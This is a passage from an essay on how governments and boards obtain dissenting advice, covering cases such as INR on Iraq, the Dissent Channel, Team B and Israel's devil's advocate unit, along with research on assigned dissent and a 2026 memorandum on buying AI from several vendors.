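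INR had more effect on its own boss, Secretary of State Colin Powell. It flagged 38 claims as weak or unsupported in a draft of his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, and his team removed or changed 28 of them, according to a Senate investigation. The speech still made the case against Iraq, and the United States invaded the next month.

INR correctly dissented from the other agencies on Iraq's nuclear weapons, but it shared their mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A leader who assumes an office is generally independent because it once dissented correctly could easily miss such a shared error.

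The dispute over the tubes also shows that rival offices don't always need different data. INR relied on technical experts at the Energy Department, who had looked at the same tubes as the CIA and concluded that they suited conventional rockets. This disagreement was possible because the raw evidence was shared. If the CIA had shared only a summary describing the tubes as centrifuge parts, INR would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

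### A channel for any diplomat

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send policy objections to the department's leaders without their supervisors' approval. The rules forbid reprisals and call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The embassy officer in the invented blockade might not get a reply until after the island had run out of food.

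One of the earliest messages in the State Department's Dissent Channel came in April 1971 from Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues, who condemned Washington's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon and Kissinger kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post. He didn't know that Pakistan was secretly helping to arrange Kissinger's trip to China. That doesn't refute his moral objection, but it meant he couldn't propose an option that addressed Nixon's main reason for staying silent.

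In July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable and replied. A day after the cable, the White House announced an evacuation programme for Afghans who had worked with the United States, probably too soon for the cable to have caused it. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

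The Kabul dissent reached the secretary much faster than the rules required and dealt with something he could still change. It may have added urgency, but there is no clear evidence that it altered the plan. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for strikes on Syria's government. Someone leaked their memo to the public, but Barack Obama didn't order the strikes.

The State Department's Dissent Channel works better for recording objections than for developing options. It gives dissenters no analysts, no access to secrets beyond their own work and no seat at the meeting where options are discussed. Dissents go only as far as the State Department, and a secretary who disagrees with one has no obligation to tell the president. An AI tool could help a few diplomats estimate what their proposal would cost, but it couldn't get them into the meeting.

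### Team B

In 1976, CIA director George H.W. Bush let teams of outsiders challenge the agency's estimate of Soviet military power. The three teams examined air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. The objectives team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, caused most of the controversy and is usually what people mean by "Team B".

The outsiders on Team B had secret intelligence, expert members and access to the CIA director, which most dissenters lack. They argued that the CIA focused too much on counting weapons and too little on Soviet intentions. The official 1976 estimate was more pessimistic than earlier ones, although researchers still dispute how much of the change was due to Team B. Several of its members later served under Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up followed similar thinking.

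The exercise influenced policy, but many of its claims were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. Team B also found no evidence of a new Soviet way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one.

The organisers had deliberately chosen hawks for the panel on objectives, and nobody set up an equivalent panel to argue that the CIA was exaggerating the threat. In a 1989 review, the CIA concluded that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces were modernising. The most useful view may therefore have been one that neither team presented.

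In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, Bush hired an advocate for one side and relied on the CIA to be neutral. The same problem can arise when someone tells an AI system to attack a plan. If the system argues only that the plan is too timid, the leader may conclude that the original plan was the most cautious option.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate unit after it failed to foresee the Arab attack that began the 1973 war. The unit is often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the research division, wrote that the unit employed respected, experienced officers and sent its papers to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers.

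The unit did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack of 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head had written several warnings in the preceding weeks that Hamas might soon attack or escalate. The army nevertheless left the Gaza border lightly defended. If those reports are accurate, the unit had raised the alarm and had a way to reach senior officers, but the officers did not act.

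Another warning came from an intelligence analyst who had no assigned duty to disagree. *The New York Times* reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 the analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginary". It isn't clear whether Israel's top leaders saw the plan.

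An objection from a permanent devil's advocate is weaker evidence of an error than one from an analyst who believes it. Suppose 10% of assessments are wrong, and an analyst objects to half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. An assessment the analyst objects to then has about a 53% chance of being wrong. If a unit objects to every assessment because that is its job, the chance stays at 10%. The leader has to read the unit's argument to learn anything from its objection, and busy leaders may stop reading.

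### Assigned and genuine dissent in experiments

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways of running a meeting. They had small groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups worked towards consensus. In others, some members acted as devil's advocates and criticised the proposed plan. The rest used *dialectical inquiry*, in which one side presented a plan and the other built a rival plan on opposing assumptions.

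Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, the two methods that involved conflict, both led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. The difference matters when leaders might miss options, because dialectical inquiry always produces a second plan, while a devil's advocate can finish without proposing anything.

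The consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A leader who judges decision processes by how staff feel about them might therefore drop the more useful one.

In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether dissenters have to believe what they argue. They compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The real dissenter led others to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

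Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar conclusion in a study of employees and managers, *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). Groups tended to look for information that supported their first choice, and genuine disagreement reduced that tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

These findings are compatible because Schweiger and colleagues compared assigned dissent with no dissent, while the later experiments compared it with sincere dissent. Assigned dissent seems useful when everybody agrees, but a leader who can find someone with a sincere objection should invite that person instead. However, all the tasks were short and artificial, and nobody risked a career by disagreeing.

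An AI devil's advocate is assigned dissent, and everyone knows it was told to object. This may help explain the weak results from the GPT-3.5 experiment. Software could be more useful for finding officials who already disagree. It could search earlier memos for objections to similar plans and put the people who wrote them in touch with the leader's office.

### Buying from several vendors

Purchasing rules affect advice earlier than dissent rights do, because they determine which models and data an office has when it starts drafting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, sets out how US national security agencies should buy and use AI. It blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement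 processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors.

NSPM-11 treats dependence on one vendor as a supply problem. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, likewise describes the purchasing rule as a hedge that keeps any single company from becoming a choke point in his assessment with Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

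Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar reason in September, calling it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He worried that a single vendor might fall behind its competitors. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. None of these reasons concerns whether the models would suggest different options.

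NSPM-11 contains nothing about dissent, alternative options or competing advice. The red-team exercises it mentions, in which people play the attacker, would test the security of AI companies' technology, not the government's plans.

Having several vendors could still help a little. An officer can put the same question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one of them may raise an option that the others missed. But different companies' models often make the same mistakes, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to ask more than one. If three offices each picked one of three models at random, they would all pick different ones only 22% of the time, and even less often if most people preferred the same model.

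Another provision, Section 3(b), tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. This would strengthen the government's control over its suppliers, but it could also leave agencies with fewer models that offer different answers.

### Sharing data without sharing conclusions

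Section 4(f) could affect the independence of advice more than the vendor rule. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models for their common work. Another provision directs agencies to share customised AI tools across the national security system where possible.

These exchanges could make rival offices more alike, because an error in a shared model or dataset could reach every department before anyone noticed it.

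The same exchanges could strengthen a weak office. INR's dissent on the aluminium tubes depended on evidence and expertise from elsewhere in the government, and Blood's dissent suffered because he didn't know about the China talks. A small office that can search the Pentagon's raw reports has a better chance of building a serious alternative.

When agencies exchange satellite images, cables and technical measurements, offices can still interpret them differently. If the agencies share a model that labels the images or a summary of the cables, some of the interpretation is shared too. Section 4(f) covers both data and models, and doesn't distinguish between material that supports disagreement and material that discourages it.

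Office rules can also remove variety. One US official described to Vincent an order barring staff from the official's office if they brought a product they hadn't put through AI at least once. Part of the aim was to make people learn the tools. But such a rule makes using AI a condition of reaching the official, who is left with no paper written entirely by people for comparison.

### After the October deadline

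There is little public evidence of how agencies have carried out sections 4(a) and 4(f) since the deadline. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the work may be secret.

On 20 October the Pentagon issued new guidance on buying AI, but it serves a different purpose. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes it as support for a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" and a later White House budget office memo. The order requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The guidance provides templates for asking vendors to document compliance and for writing the requirements into contracts.

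A model whose answers include contradictory evidence would be useful to a leader, because that evidence often leads to a different option. But applying the same neutrality rules to every language model doesn't make the models differ, and could make them more alike. According to the guidance, a contractor further from the model's original developer may also have less information about it. An office that buys a planning tool from a reseller may therefore struggle to find out whether the tool shares hidden weaknesses with another office's.

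Much of the move to several vendors happened before the deadline, and some of it before NSPM-11. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by mid-September. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* that the CIA was trying to cut its acquisition process to six months. These steps are consistent with section 4(a), but section 4(a) may not have caused them.

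Money and computing power will also limit how many different models agencies can use. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that "we don't have the capacity". Stanley wants models that fit each task, to reduce running costs. That could lead offices to choose different specialised models, or push them all towards the cheapest one that works. Putting every question to three models would add to the shortage, so it makes more sense to reserve this for major decisions.

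A purchasing rule that aimed for independent advice would differ considerably from NSPM-11. For major decisions, it could require at least one office to work from the original sources with a different model, or without AI. It could also require vendors to identify the model inside each product. Before buying a second model, an agency could test how often that model fails on the same planning problems as the first, and how often it produces a workable option the first missed.

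The government may soon have a good opportunity to run such tests. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to develop standard methods for testing AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA also wants access to every AI model and has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Most tests rate one model at a time, but an agency with access to many models could also measure how much they overlap.

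### Which design suits which decision

The designs have different weaknesses, as the table shows. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Design | Independence | Access | Resources | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' right to disagree | Moderate, since the services compete but share the Pentagon's outlook | President, alongside the chairman's advice | Large service staffs | Fast if the member hears in time | Low |
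| State Department's intelligence bureau | High on some questions, low on others | Secretary of state directly, president mainly through joint estimates | Small expert staff | Days to weeks | Moderate and permanent |
| Dissent Channel | High, but limited by what dissenters know | Secretary of state and senior officials | Almost none | Up to 60 working days for a reply | Very low |
| Team B | High from the CIA, but only one viewpoint | CIA director | Outside experts with secret data | Months | High |
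| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Moderate, since it sits inside military intelligence | Senior decision-makers, at least on paper | Small expert staff | Days | Low |
| Several AI vendors | Low unless offices use different models and sources | None without a person to carry the option | Similar for every user | Very fast | High |

In a crisis, the leader needs a dissenter who already has access, staff and information, because there is no time to arrange any of them. The Joint Chiefs' right to dissent is the best model for this. A president could extend it to one civilian department, so that a named official can present an option even if the coordinator objects. That official's staff should start from raw reports and write their option before they see the AI system's draft. This could delay a meeting by an hour, which would be worthwhile for most decisions about war but impossible for missile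 defence.

A deliberate plan, which a staff prepares over weeks or months, leaves time for two teams to compete. Both should get the same raw evidence and similar budgets, build plans on opposing assumptions and then answer each other's criticism in front of the leader. This combines dialectical inquiry with the rebuttal in Krishna and Morgan's model. To avoid Team B's main flaw, the organiser should pick members who sincerely disagree and make sure every serious position has a team. The teams should also use different AI models if they can. This process takes roughly twice as much staff time as preparing one plan, so it suits a war plan better than a routine exercise.

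Company boards rarely need a permanent dissent office, and most couldn't justify the expense. They can give outside directors a small research budget, direct access to division managers and the right to add an option to the board papers. Britain's corporate governance code has long encouraged companies to pay for independent professional advice when directors need it.

For a large takeover, the board should also look at how its advisers are paid. An investment bank that gets most of its fee only if the deal closes has a strong reason not to look for a better use of the company's money. The board could pay a second adviser a fixed fee to make the best case against buying, and give that adviser the company's original figures instead of the summary from management's AI.
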